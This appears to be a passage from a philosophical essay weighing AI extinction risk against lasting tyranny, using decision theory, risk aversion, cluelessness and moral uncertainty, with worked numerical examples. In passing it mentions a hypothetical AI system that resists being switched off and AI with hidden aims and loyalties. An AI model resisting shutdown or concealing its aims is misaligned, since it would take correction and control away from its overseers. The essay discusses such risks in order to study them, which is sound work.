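If extinction would be much worse than anything else, preventing it may seem to justify almost any means, including tyranny. Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) considers when extreme stakes override other moral rules. He starts by assuming that they do whenever the difference in expected utility is extremely large or, if nobody can calculate that reliably, whenever some of the possible outcomes differ enormously. The second condition is very permissive, because people can imagine enormously different outcomes for almost any important decision.

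Kavka then narrows the assumption to cases that meet three conditions. The act must prevent great harm rather than produce a benefit. People must be likely to suffer serious injustices without it. The act must also involve at most a small risk of doing something that is always wrong, such as deliberately killing innocent people. In his view, nuclear deterrence could meet the last condition because a threat that works is never carried out.

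A programme to prevent extinction by imposing a world dictatorship would not meet the last condition. Its leaders would routinely have to imprison or kill innocent opponents, so the wrong would be close to certain. Kavka's reasoning might support threatening sanctions against a country that builds a dangerous AI, but it does not extend to policy B if the world authority is brutal from the start. A strict consequentialist could reject the last condition and accept the dictatorship, but would need to be very sure that it would prevent extinction.

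### Aversion to risk

Many people would prefer a safe option to a risky one with a slightly higher expected value, and it seems natural that they should be especially cautious about extinction. In the standard theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sums up as maximising expected utility, such caution comes from how much people value each outcome. If a second million pounds is worth less to someone than the first, she will turn down an even bet that would either win her the second or lose her the first. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, found that where catastrophes are possible, cautious and reckless people who maximise utility tend to make the same choices, and may all fail to avoid a catastrophe that would be cheap to avoid.

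Lara Buchak's theory in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) lets people give extra weight directly to worse outcomes. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each further improvement multiplied by a weighted chance of getting at least that much. A cautious person might square the chances, so that 98% counts as only about 96%.

In the two-policy example, extinction is worth 0, a tyranny followed by recovery 9,990 centuries, and no disaster 10,000. If recovery is certain, policy A scores

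0.98² × 9,990 + 0.93² × 10 ≈ 9,603,

and policy B scores about 9,797. B's lead is roughly 194 centuries, about double its lead in expected value. That looks like support for putting extinction first.

But a tyranny with neutral lives that never gives way to anything better is also worth 0. If the chance of recovery is 90%, the chance of losing the whole future is 2.5% under A (2% from extinction and 0.5% from tyranny) and 3% under B (1% and 2%). Caution then favours A, again by a margin about twice as large as the one in expected value. The recovery probability at which the policies are equal stays at about 93%, so greater fear of the worst outcome does not help to choose between them, because both can lead to it.

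If the future might be worse than nothing, caution can even count against survival. Say that survival has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 40% chance of one worth −100. Its expected value is +20, so survival is better than extinction, which is worth 0. If a cautious person squares the 60%, the value of survival becomes

−100 + 0.6² × 200 = −28.

Richard Pettigrew used an argument of this kind in *Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction* (2022) to show that people who add up all future welfare and are averse to risk may have to favour hastening extinction. Very few people would act on that conclusion, and it is better evidence against combining the two assumptions than for extinction. The argument also shows why a cautious person should not think only about survival. In this example, lowering the chance of the miserable future from 40% to 25% makes survival worth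 12.5 even after the squaring.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

All these rules work only if people know roughly what their policies would do, and people plainly don't know that over a thousand years. Saving one child changes who meets whom, which children are born and eventually who governs. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Hilary Greaves has argued that it is fairly harmless when there is no reason to expect the unknown effects to be good rather than bad, because they then cancel out in expectation. The problem is harder when there are good reasons to expect good effects and good reasons to expect bad ones.

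It is often difficult to tell whether work on AI or government will help or harm. A method that makes AI more reliable also makes it easier to sell, which could speed up a race between developers. Helping a democratic movement might bring down a dictator, or provoke him into buying better surveillance.

A hypothetical safety programme could lower the risk of extinction by 2 in 10,000, gaining two good centuries, or backfire and raise it by 1 in 10,000, losing one. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected gain is half a century. But if the evidence only narrows the probability of success to between 20% and 70%, the expected gain could be anything from −0.4 to +1.1 centuries. Some philosophers would say that there is then no fact about whether the programme is worth funding.

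Work with measurable benefits, such as road audits or bed nets, has equally unknown effects on the next thousand years. Switching to it therefore makes sense only for someone who gives those effects little weight. It is better to look for work that is less likely to backfire and to check early for signs of failure.

### Dividing the effort

Priorities also depend on how people handle moral uncertainty. Someone may be 60% confident in the total view and 40% confident in a person-affecting view that counts every generation's losses. If they followed only the likelier theory, they would put all their resources into work on extinction and ignore a 40% chance that the theory is wrong.

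Averaging over the theories in proportion to confidence tends to favor the theory with the largest numbers, even though it sounds fairer. With 10,000 centuries at stake, even 10% confidence in the total view contributes 1,000 centuries to the average, which can outweigh everything that matters on the other theories. This is the problem of fanaticism again, applied to moral theories. There is also no agreed way to convert one theory's units into another's, for example to work out how many good centuries are equivalent to one unjust imprisonment.

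The moral parliament that Bostrom mentioned is an attempt to avoid this. Each theory gets seats in proportion to one's confidence in it, and imaginary delegates bargain over what to do. If confidence is split 60–40, the simplest result is to divide the money the same way. The delegates might do better by agreeing to fund work that lowers both risks, such as auditing AI systems for hidden aims and loyalties. But nobody has settled how the delegates should bargain, so people can too easily imagine them reaching the agreement they already favoured.

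Diminishing returns are a reason to divide effort even without moral doubt. If each doubling of spending on a problem does the same amount of good, the world should divide its budget in proportion to the good a doubling does for each problem. If doubling spending on preventing extinction does three times as much good as doubling spending on preventing tyranny, the world should spend 75% on the first and 25% on the second. A small donor should usually give everything to whichever cause is further below its proper share, because one donation hardly changes the returns.

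*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* gives a more practical reason to hedge. Someone who thinks only about the most dangerous scenario, in which AI improves suddenly and is very hard to control, may favor a single project that beats all its rivals. If the world turns out less dangerous, that project will have concentrated power needlessly. Cooperative plans do better across a range of scenarios and fail less badly, although they might be too slow for the worst case.

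The division can also change over time. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* accepts deterrence only if, among other conditions, governments lower the risk of nuclear war in the near term and try to rely less on nuclear weapons in the long term. A similar approach to AI would allow strict emergency controls on the most powerful systems but set a date for the controls to expire, so that a measure against extinction did not turn into a permanent government. The date would help only if someone outside the authority running the controls could enforce it.

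### The argument from urgency

In May 2023 a large group of researchers and company leaders signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They thought most of the signatories believed that runaway AI was some way off and would require an unpredictable scientific advance. But existing systems were already causing harm, and governments and companies could use them to undermine freedom. A "rogue human" with AI's help would probably be able to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. They also noted that the rules industry leaders proposed would strengthen those leaders' own position.

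Part of this is dated, because some people who fear extinction no longer think it is far away. Hubinger's estimate, for example, covers only the next ten years. The concern about power has held up better. Narayanan returned to it with Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades. They recommend making society more resilient and warn that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations would concentrate power.

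Urgency depends on what is lost by waiting, and the date of the harm is only part of that. If a town's dam will fail in twenty years and a new one takes twenty years to build, the town has to start now. AI safety could be like this if reliable methods take many years to develop. But waiting also allows present harms to cause irreversible losses, as when a child dies because officials stole the clinic's budget. Preventing a lasting tyranny may be urgent for the same reason as AI safety, because both could become impossible once powerful AI is controlled by the wrong people or by no one.

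The "rogue human" argument is also about probability, and has to be combined with an estimate of the loss. Given the range of estimates for recovery that are consistent with history, a thousand-year tyranny set up by such a person would have to be between two and twenty times as likely as extinction for the two to have the same expected loss.

Lazar and colleagues doubt that people who neglect the AI risks they already face will manage later ones any better, and they want institutions that can deal with both. Their argument is convincing for some institutions. A regulator that has investigated hundreds of AI accidents will probably respond better to a serious one. But it would learn very little from rules against biased hiring software about how to handle a system that resists being switched off, so work on present harms can't replace all of the work on extinction.

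### Ranking by one factor alone

A ranking based only on stakes would treat every way of killing everyone as equally important. AI would tie with a physics experiment that somebody fears might destroy the planet. Calling extinction infinitely bad makes this problem worse. One per cent of an infinite loss is as large as two per cent, so any two policies with even a tiny chance of extinction would tie. Stakes alone also wouldn't always put extinction above tyranny, since an unrecoverable dystopia can be just as bad or worse.

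Ranking by probability alone puts bribery above nuclear war, because an official somewhere is certain to take a bribe today. The ranking also depends on how people describe the dangers. Some country will almost certainly have a dictator next year, but Caplan gave only a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government that lasts a thousand years. Someone who wanted extinction from AI to look unlikely could divide a 3% risk into a 1% risk from engineered viruses, 1% from war machines and 1% from lost farmland, and rank each below tyranny. Multiplying each probability by the loss prevents this, because the expected losses from the three parts still add up to 300 of the 10,000 centuries, the same as for the undivided risk.
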